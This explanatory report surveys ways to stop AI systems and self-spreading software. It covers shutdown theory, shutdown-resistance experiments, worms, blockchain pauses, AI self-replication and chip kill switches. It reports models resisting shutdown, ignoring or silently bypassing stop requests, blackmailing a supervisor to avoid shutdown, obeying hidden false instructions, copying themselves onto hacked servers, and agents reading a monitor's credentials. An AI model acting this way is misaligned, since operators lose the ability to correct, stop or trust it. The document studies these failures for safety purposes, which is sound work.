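The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are consistent in several ways. The First Theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about what happens after it chooses, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad objects to this assumption with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes will treat disobedience as a drawback. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if agents would otherwise cause a catastrophe even after a clear warning, which the theorems don't show.

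Thorstad's reply is more convincing for catastrophes, which are his subject, than for everyday work. An emphatic warning of disaster is strong evidence that something is wrong. If an operator tells a coding agent to stop halfway through a repair, the agent has much less reason to think that finishing would do harm.

Thornley intended the theorems to help designers look for an assumption that a safe agent could break. Thorstad describes one such attempt, in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple game-playing agents to have no preference between shorter and longer games. In some games an agent could press a button to play for longer and collect more coins, but the trained agents did this only about half the time. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, such an agent averages about 50 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100.

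Thorstad considers this a lot to give up for safety. It is probably a small loss for an office agent whose operator decides how long it runs, but it would be a serious one for a delivery robot, which should avoid driving off a cliff.

### A system whose main goal is to be switched off

Conitzer develops an older idea of giving an AI system the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and an off switch lies between them. If the system is capable enough to escape the inner sandbox, it uses the switch to shut itself down. Otherwise, it does the useful work because that is the best it can achieve.

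For example, the designers could set up a web page that switches the system off as soon as the system visits it. If the system ever gained unrestricted internet access, it would visit the page. Conitzer describes the design as a tripwire that the system tries to trip.

The design works only if every dangerous ability also gives the system an easy way to reach the switch, and if training produces the intended goal. Conitzer himself raises other problems. The system might do damage while shutting itself off, for instance by creating other AI systems to keep it off. People might restart it with a stronger inner sandbox each time it shut down, until the safeguard was useless. They might also come to depend on a system that one day escapes the inner sandbox and shuts itself off.

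Thornley's First Theorem suggests that a system that wants to be switched off will try to make that happen. If it can't reach the switch itself, it could behave badly enough that its operators switch it off.

### Experiments with maths problems

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. According to Thorstad's summary, 13 models solved a series of maths problems, and partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

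Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% of runs for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argue that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs without advance instructions, and in 84% after being told to allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in every run when told it would be wiped and replaced by a newer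 model.

The same instructions worked in all 500 runs with o3 and with o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion. In a third of the failures without advance instructions, it included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Palisade Research, which designed the original test, had meanwhile published a follow-up in which clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs, which they took as further evidence that the models were very sensitive to wording. An operator can therefore write an instruction that seems clear and still not get reliable compliance.

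Their explanation fits this experiment well, but it doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. A commenter on their article also argued that ignoring a shutdown to finish a task is what the coffee argument predicts. Until the problem is fixed, the agent keeps running whatever its motive, so the motive matters to an operator mainly because it suggests a remedy. If the cause is confusion, better instructions should help.

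Another experiment is harder to explain by unclear instructions. Thorstad reports that Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to a passage from the study quoted under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article, most models resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

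### Tests of 2026 models

Newer models usually stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents doing programming work and observed how a model responded. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six different requests at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

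The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The failure rate was 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results and two further tests without signatures, one with a genuine request and one with a false request that the researchers hid in a file or database result the agent read during its task.

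| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

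Without signatures, the models that ignored fewer genuine stop requests mostly obeyed more false ones. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed most of the false ones, while Qwen obeyed no false requests but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. Fable 5's 23% is therefore not simply disobedience, because the model could not tell whether the request was real, and it stopped every time when signatures were available.

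A valid signature on a stop request doesn't make every model comply. In the recordings of real developers, 61% of the failures came after the agent had verified the signature. Some agents prioritized finishing or submitting their work. Kimi treated a budget warning with an instruction to stop as a reason to work faster.

Agents also rarely said they were refusing. In the tests without signatures, 77% of the agents that failed to stop simply carried on with the task. An operator who waits for a stated refusal would miss most of these cases, so operators should watch what the agent does.

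These rates can't be compared directly with the 88% to 95% in the maths experiment, where the models received a warning about a coming shutdown rather than an order to stop. Biyani and colleagues also tested only whether agents obey a stop request they have received, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

The models may also have behaved better because they detected that they were being tested. Two other AI models, used as judges, estimated the probability that a transcript was a test. Their estimates were about 95% or more for the two benchmarks and 79% for the developer recordings, close to the 81% for transcripts of real use. The developer recordings are probably the best guide to everyday behaviour, and Qwen failed to stop 6.1% of the time in them.

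### Relying on the system's cooperation

If an operator sends a stop request to 1,000 agents and 1.4% ignore it, 14 keep running. The real number could be much higher, because agents that use the same model for similar work are likely to fail together. In the developer recordings, Qwen ignored a plain request to stop 18% of the time, three times its average for all six requests. Every request in the tests was delivered, as were the stop texts sent by Lee and colleagues, so the failure rates leave out requests that never arrive.

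Asking an agent to stop is still a useful first step, and the experiments suggest ways to make the request work better. The agent's standing instructions should say that stopping takes priority over any task and explain how to stop. Operators should sign the request and let the agent know that its unfinished work will be saved, which removes one reason to delay. They should keep the time of a planned shutdown out of any email or files the agent can read, so that it cannot act beforehand.

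Some agents will ignore even a good stop request, so operators still need a control outside the agent. When they practise using it, they can tell a harmless agent to ignore the request, so that the drill tests the control rather than the agent's cooperation.

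## Stopping worms, botnets and blockchains that no one operator controls

A control outside the program helps only if someone has authority over the machine the program runs on. Worms, which copy themselves from one computer to another, run on machines that belong to thousands of strangers. Botnets, which are networks of infected machines controlled by whoever infected them, are also spread across many owners. Nobody has a complete list of the copies, and defenders usually can't send a command to all of them. Any copy that survives a clean-up can reinfect the cleaned machines unless their owners have also fixed the weakness that let it in.

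### When the number of copies falls

Suppose each copy of a worm makes b new copies an hour, and the owners of infected machines remove a share m of all copies each hour. The number of copies, N, then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − m)N,

so it falls only if m is greater than b. In other words, the average copy has to disappear before it has replaced itself.

If a worm is on 1,000 machines and each infects one more every ten hours, b is 0.1. If owners clean 8% of infected machines an hour, the worm still grows by 2% an hour and has about 1,610 copies after a day. If they clean 12%, it shrinks to about 620. Defenders can also reduce b. If the worm picks its targets at random and half of the vulnerable machines get a security update, b falls to 0.05. Cleaning 8% an hour then shrinks the worm to about 480 copies after a day.

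Clean-up teams can handle only so many machines an hour, so starting early helps. This worm grows by 10% an hour, so a team that cleans 80 machines an hour can eliminate it at 700 copies, when it adds 70 an hour, but not at 1,000, when it adds 100. If the team stops with even ten copies left, the worm will grow back to 1,000 in about two days.

### WannaCry's accidental kill switch

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread through a weakness in Windows, on machines whose owners hadn't installed the fix Microsoft had released two months earlier. According to the security company Sophos, each copy first checked whether a particular web domain was live, and stopped if it was. Nobody had registered the domain, so the copies kept running.

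Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the domain that day without knowing what it would do. His job was to find ways of tracking botnets, and he had registered several thousand such domains in the past year (Hutchins, 2017). New copies of the worm now got an answer from the domain and stopped. In the growth condition, b fell to almost zero on every machine that could reach the domain, and nobody had to find those machines first. Registering the domain did not unlock any files, though, and could not protect a machine on a closed network.

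Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) gives two theories of why the check was there. The worm's creators may have wanted a way to stop it if it got out of hand, or they may have wanted to hide it from analysts, who often run malware in a closed test environment that answers every web request. A copy that got an answer would do nothing, because the answer suggested it was running in such an environment.

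Either way, the defenders depended on a control that their opponents had built and could remove. New variants appeared within days. Suiche (2017) stopped one on 14 May by registering its new domain, and described another that spread but could not encrypt files because part of it was corrupted. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported registering a further domain, which infected machines were contacting about once a second. The makers of these variants had changed the domain but kept the check, when they could just as easily have deleted it and made the worm impossible to stop by registering a domain.

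### Conficker, the worm that stayed

Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was harder to stop because its copies checked a long, changing list of domains for instructions. A group of companies, universities and internet bodies registered or blocked those domains before the worm's author could use them. This worked well against the first two versions, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*.

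The worm's author responded in February 2009 with a version that used many more domains, spread across 103 national registries. These registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, and local laws sometimes hindered blocking, according to SecurityWeek. The new version still managed to update nearly a million machines. Afilias, a company that runs domain registries, had alone blocked more than 300,000 names and expected the total to pass a million within the year, according to InternetNews' *Conficker*.

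The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, so domains mattered less. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that a later version deleted itself in May 2009 but left this direct network in place.

The American government paid for a review of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). It concluded that the working group had kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet but had failed to clean the infected computers, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* reported that the blocking was still going on in 2011. By the three tests for restored control, this was only containment, because the computers were still infected and the author was kept from doing much harm only as long as volunteers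 kept blocking domains.

A botnet that depends on a few central servers is easier for the police to stop. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to spread other malware. In April they used its own update system to delete the program from infected machines. But the police had not stopped everyone who could make new copies, and by November Emotet was spreading again because another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version on machines it already controlled.

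### Who can pause a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers with different owners. Some of these computers, called validators, check new transactions and add them. Programs stored on the blockchain, called smart contracts, let people lend and exchange money without a bank. A thief who finds a bug in a contract can empty it in minutes, and there may be no company that can stop the theft. Many projects therefore build an emergency pause into their contracts.

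*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 emergency interventions, from pausing one feature of a contract to halting a whole chain. The table groups them by who made the decision. The last column is a success score that appears to be the share of the money that was saved.

| Who decides | Cases | Typical time to contain the theft | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
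| Holders of a special key | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| An appointed council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or other community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Votes look best only because they usually come last. In several of those five cases, someone else had already frozen the money, and the vote decided what to do with it. The times also start with the first credible alert, so they leave out the period before anyone noticed. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022 went undetected for six days.

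Giving a few people a pause key is fast but risky, because they could misuse it or lose it to a thief. Elem and Talmon put this trade-off into a formula. For a single type of attack, it is

expected cost = C + p × (T × r + B),

where C is the standing cost of concentrating power, p the probability of an attack, T the time to contain it, r the rate of loss, and B the disruption that the pause causes. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening this year and would drain $1 million a minute. Keyholders who need 30 minutes leave an expected loss of $3 million, and a council that needs 90 minutes leaves $9 million. The key is then the better choice unless concentrating power that much costs at least $6 million a year more than having a council.

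Nobody can measure C precisely, and Elem and Talmon recommend the formula only as an aid to thinking. They also give B the same value however long the pause lasts. That is hard to accept for a lending service, since customers suffer more when they can't withdraw their money for three days than when they can't for an hour.

### BNB Chain, Sui and Balancer

Three large thefts show how much the result depends on what people can pause and how quickly they can agree to do it.

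| Theft | Taken | Saved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | About $570 million | About $470 million stayed within reach | Chain running again after about 9 hours |
| Cetus, on Sui, May 2025 | About $223 million | $162 million frozen, then recovered | Freeze began within 80 minutes |
| Balancer, November 2025 | $95 million to $128 million, depending on the count | $19 million protected by pauses, about $26 million recovered | Newer pools paused 21 minutes after the first alert |

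On 6 October 2022 a thief forged proofs to withdraw 2 million BNB, the currency of BNB Chain, from a service that links its two blockchains. The chain had no central off switch. BNB Chain (2022) describes contacting validators one by one to ask them to stop. It had 44 validators, 26 of them active, in different time zones, which delayed the halt. The thief got away with about $100 million, of which $7 million was soon frozen, according to CoinDesk (2022). The attack began around 6 p.m. New York time, and the chain's team announced the restart at 2:53 a.m., according to The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million*.

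The halt saved most of the money but also stopped everyone else's transactions on the chain. It was possible because the chain had only 26 validators to call, and the same approach would hardly work with thousands.

The response to the Cetus theft on 22 May 2025 was more precise. Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, disabled its main pools of money within 30 minutes, but by then the thief had taken about $223 million. Sui's validators then began refusing transactions from the thief's addresses. A transaction on Sui needs the support of validators with more than two thirds of the stake, the coins that determine their voting power, so validators with a third can block it. Validators with that much stake joined in, which froze $162 million, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. The thief had already moved about $60 million off the chain.

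Recovering the frozen money required changing Sui's software so that it could move the coins without the thief's signature. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) limited this power to two transactions specified in advance. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted in favour, and the money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys, held by Cetus, the foundation and an auditing firm. Cetus reopened on 8 June. Its customers got back 85% to 99% of their money, depending on the pool, helped by a $30 million loan from the foundation and $7 million from the exchange's reserves, according to Unchained. Cetus planned to make up the rest in its own tokens.

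On 3 November 2025 a thief used one flaw to steal from Balancer, another exchange, on several blockchains. Balancer paused its newer pools within 21 minutes of the first alert, with help from an automated monitoring service, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. AMBCrypto reported that those pauses protected $19.3 million. But Balancer had designed its pools so that the power to pause them would expire, because customers wanted contracts that nobody could interfere with. That power had already expired in the older pools, so Balancer could not stop the thief from emptying them.

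Others tried to freeze or recover the stolen money, with mixed results. StakeWise, whose tokens the thief had taken, destroyed the tokens in his wallet and issued new ones, which recovered $20.7 million. The Sonic blockchain froze his account within two hours, but Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the money was lost anyway. The freeze blocked transfers that the account made itself, but the thief could still sign a permission that let a different account move the money. Changing an AI agent's password can leave a similar gap.

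### The dispute over central power

Many people use blockchains because no bank or government can take their money, so even a popular freeze worries them. After the Cetus theft, critics warned that someone could later abuse the power to freeze funds, or that regulators could force validators to use it. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reports that Marc Zeller, who leads governance at the lending service Aave, wrote that Aave would never operate on Sui.

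The Sui Foundation replied that it cannot block addresses or control validators. This is formally true, but the validators made the change in coordination with the foundation and without a public vote, so its informal influence is clearly large. The vote five days later was more open, and the foundation excluded its own stake. But the vote came too late to authorise the freeze, and validators who had already frozen the coins were unlikely to vote to give them back to a thief.

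One compromise is to let a few people act quickly but make their power temporary. StakeWise's team proposed giving up its emergency power after using it. Elem and Talmon warn against letting such powers expire on a fixed date, as Balancer's did. They recommend that a pause power expire only once the contract has met set security goals, and that councils be renewed regularly. A freeze could also lapse after a few days unless a vote confirms it.

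Even 21 minutes is slow when a thief can empty a contract in a single transaction, so some projects now check each transaction before it takes effect. They list results that should never occur, and the chain drops any transaction that would produce one. Linea, another blockchain, introduced such a system in January 2026. Elem and Talmon claim that its design rules out false alarms, but a badly written rule would still block honest customers. Whoever runs the checks can also refuse transactions, so the system doesn't settle the dispute over central power.

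### Can AI systems spread like worms?

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can copy themselves onto machines they break into. They gave agents a single instruction to break into a server, steal its login details and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

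| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |

The highest figure does not strictly measure self-replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as deploying a complete replica, including the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the model). Claude and GPT ran on their developers' servers and could not access their weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Progress has still been fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of runs.

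The copies could also replicate. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three further servers in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Copies of the larger Qwen model succeeded less often further along the chain, in 9% of attempts at the second server and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals.

There is much less evidence about whether a copy could survive an attempt to remove it. Air and colleagues ended their demonstration after the third server, and nobody was trying to clean the machines. They cite RepliBench, an earlier set of tests that measured persistence among other skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 types of task in RepliBench when given ten tries, but the tests measured each skill separately. The UK's AI Security Institute, which they also cite, has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

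Outside the laboratory, a copy with a 6% success rate would need about 16 attempts on suitable servers to replace itself, or about 70 if refusals count. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, so the copy would have time for more than 200 attempts. Finding enough suitable servers would be a bigger obstacle than time, and the comparison with worms is weakest on this point.

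WannaCry could run on almost any Windows machine without the update, but the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Few servers on the internet have them, and Air and colleagues expect finding vulnerable ones to be the main bottleneck. Their experiment skipped this step by telling the agent which server to attack. Each server also had an easy weakness, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The measured rates are probably far too high for real networks, although better software around the model could raise them.

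An agent could avoid the hardware problem by copying only its program and continuing to use a model on a company's servers. But the company could then cut off every copy at once, much as the police seized Emotet's servers. The agent could also try to train a new model on its own answers, which doesn't require access to its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small models can reproduce and evolve this way, but that doing so is still technically and economically infeasible for large ones.

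The hardware limit is weakening as smaller models improve. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre GPU, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and Air and colleagues expect it to fit on the best consumer graphics cards. Someone releasing such an agent could rent its first servers instead of breaking into them. If models of this size become good at finding and attacking ordinary computers that have these cards, defenders would face a problem much more like Conficker, with infected machines all over the world whose owners don't know they need cleaning.

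## Stopping AI through chips, data centres and networks

Every copy of an AI model needs a chip and electricity to run, so people can in principle stop it without controlling its software. They can cut the power, close the cloud account it runs in, or sell only chips that need a valid licence to work. Some people have proposed attacking networks to stop an AI system that has spread across the internet.

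### Cutting the power

Disconnecting a data centre from the mains does not by itself stop its servers, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards. Even when the generators failed at Google's London site in October 2026, the batteries kept the servers running for about seven minutes.

Anyone cutting the power to a data centre would have to disconnect its batteries and generators too. Staff inside the building can do this at the panels that feed the servers. A power company can't do it from outside, and the generators may run for days on a large tank of diesel.

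Cutting the power may also move the work elsewhere. In London, automatic failover sent work to neighbouring data centres, and it could have moved an AI agent running there too, even if the agent wasn't trying to escape. Whoever cuts the power therefore has to turn off failover first. Everyone else who uses the building also loses service, and restarting the data centre safely can take hours, as it did in London.

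### Closing a cloud account

Closing an account is more precise, because the cloud provider turns off only one customer's rented machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-related controls on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Account closure is currently deployable, since providers routinely suspend customers. Hugging Face asked for something similar in July 2026, when it contacted Modal about the program that OpenAI's agents had hijacked.

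Closing a customer's account doesn't stop companies that own their chips, and a customer who loses one account can open another with a different provider or in a different country. The provider also has to know which account to close. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody had systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

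### A chip that stops unless it gets permission

No one can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes the reverse, a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Its designers would scatter thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each block would do a simple but essential job, such as sending data left or right, and would work as follows:

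1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce.
3. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The signed nonce is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid for that nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
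6. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so taking the chip apart reveals nothing that would help someone forge a licence.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

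The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical tampering. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of bypassing any one block without damaging the chip. If the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. But the attempts aren't independent if every block has the same design flaw, so Petrie wants several designs on each chip, including some that don't rely on cryptography.

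### How long a licence should last

A licensed chip keeps running until it uses up its allowance. If each licence covers 24 hours of work and chips renew at different times of day, half of them are still running 12 hours after the authoriser stops issuing licences. Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, an owner could make it last twice as long by running the chip at half speed. Withholding licences is therefore far too slow to stop an agent that does its damage in minutes. It is better suited to disabling stolen chips or stopping a training run that takes months.

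Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but cause more false trips. In October 2025, AWS took 2 hours 37 minutes to restore a missing database address. If a licence service had depended on that database, all chips with one-hour licences would have stopped, even though nothing was wrong with the AI running on them. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

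Some proposals would slow a chip rather than stop it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, describes licences that leave a chip running at reduced capacity when they expire. Another proposal that Ansari discusses would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them. It shows that licences can control what a chip does, but not that they would withstand a determined attacker.

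| Measure | Ansari's rating | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a data centre's power | Not rated | Possible now; London's power cut was an accident |
| Closing a cloud account | Currently deployable | In routine use |
| Licences that build on existing security features | Near-term | Proposed |
| Off switches embedded throughout a chip | Requires R&D | Design only |
| Disabling chips remotely after sale | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Proposed |

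The option in the third row could be ready soonest. Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a change to firmware, the basic software built into a device, might let existing chips support licences within a year. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features. But this version would be vulnerable to physical attack because it lacks the thousands of separate blocks.

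### Why hardware is a tempting place to intervene

The case for these measures is that large AI models need chips that few companies can make. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced kinds of chips, and that three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated production. A rule covering those companies would reach almost every new AI chip. Large training runs also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

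Governments could use the same licences to slow AI development in general. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the licences a "pause button", because governments could refuse to renew them when the risk seems too high, even for chips sold years earlier.

The argument is stronger for training the largest models than for running smaller ones. But it is getting weaker even for training, because developers are learning to spread the work over distant computers. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by leading companies' standards, but a rule aimed at large clusters of chips would miss this kind of training.

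### The objections

An off switch is a target for attackers. In August 2025 Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared them with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

Part of this argument does not apply to Petrie's design. Nvidia objected to controls that disable chips without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas a licence scheme can be public and its circuits open to inspection. The keys are still a danger, however. Anyone who stole the authoriser's secret key could issue unlimited licences, and the off switch would no longer work. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable every chip that depended on it. Thousands of security blocks do not protect against either attack.

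Petrie proposes splitting control of the keys among several parties, keeping backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. For example, if any three of five keyholders can issue a licence, an attacker would have to steal from three of them to forge licences, or stop three of them to block licences. This is much safer than one key, though reaching three keyholders in an emergency takes longer.

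Other services use the same hardware. Nvidia says its processors are used in equipment including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. A rule limited to large data-centre chips would probably not affect most of those machines, but hospitals also use software that runs in data centres. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks instead of the whole chip. That would spare other users, but the chip would have to recognise a model even after someone had slightly altered it.

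Remote disabling would make foreign customers depend on whoever held the keys. Ansari considers this the main obstacle, because many governments would refuse to give another country that much power over them. Customers might also buy other chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, says that after Congress tightened export rules for satellites in 1998, foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts. It adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The column says earlier American export controls helped Chinese suppliers, though Huawei's sales might have grown without them.

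The chips already in use lack these switches. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the companies started at the beginning of 2027, the switches would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would still work, and the market might be less concentrated by then.

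Finally, developers have published the weights of many models, so anyone with a suitable computer can run them. A licence for data-centre chips won't stop a model that fits on a gaming card, and Air and colleagues expect Qwen3.6-27B to fit on one. The licence could still limit how many copies run and how quickly they multiply, since the largest data centres have far more computing power than scattered home computers.

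### Nvidia's Sentry

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia announced a product that newspapers called a hardware kill switch. According to *Nvidia's new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control* (The Indian Express, 2026), it has two parts. OpenShell is a sandbox that limits which files, tools and websites an agent can use. Sentry is a watchdog that runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, and can isolate and shut down an agent.

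The separation matters because an agent that takes over its own machine doesn't automatically control the watchdog. In July, OpenAI's agents took over the machine running their closed environment and read the credentials of the security tool monitoring them.

Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of it trying to cross a boundary, but that figure covers only the last part of the response time. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that the companies deploying the agents have to write the rules. If the rules allow agents to use a shared software server, as OpenAI's did, Sentry may not flag messages that agents send one another through it.

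Sentry is also much narrower than the switches Nvidia opposed in 2025. It stops particular agents on equipment whose owner chose to install it, and it gives regulators no power over the chips. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes it as a safety net rather than a universal off switch. OpenShell is free to download and SpaceXAI already uses the platform, but Sentry is part of a reference design that other companies can turn into products.

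### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on chip security, would require tracking chips rather than turning them off. Chipmakers would have to monitor the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The version that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 did not rule out remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

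A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its definition of a security mechanism, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), includes software, hardware and periodic audits at the customer's site. The government would have up to a year to require such a mechanism. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners who know when an inspection is coming can move the chips beforehand. The objection is sound, although the word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits.

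A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 km in ten milliseconds, so if the answer comes back within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set it up and run it for several years. Locating a chip does not stop it from working, but under a later rule, chips that fail to prove where they are could be disabled.

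The chip industry's association calls the mechanisms the bill requires "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", in a warning that Townhall quotes. But Nvidia had privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the tracking was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America in November 2026. Later that month Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own location-checking tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool is a program on the customer's servers and can't turn a chip off remotely, according to World Journal.

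Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 3 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

### Last resorts against a rogue AI

None of these measures would reliably stop an AI system that had already copied itself to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme responses to that emergency. One country acting alone could in principle attempt any of them at short notice.

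The most violent option is a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. Its electromagnetic pulse can damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also endanger hospitals, water supplies and the communications that responders need. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) notes that other countries might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Shielded computers and those outside the affected area could keep running, so a system spread over several continents might survive.

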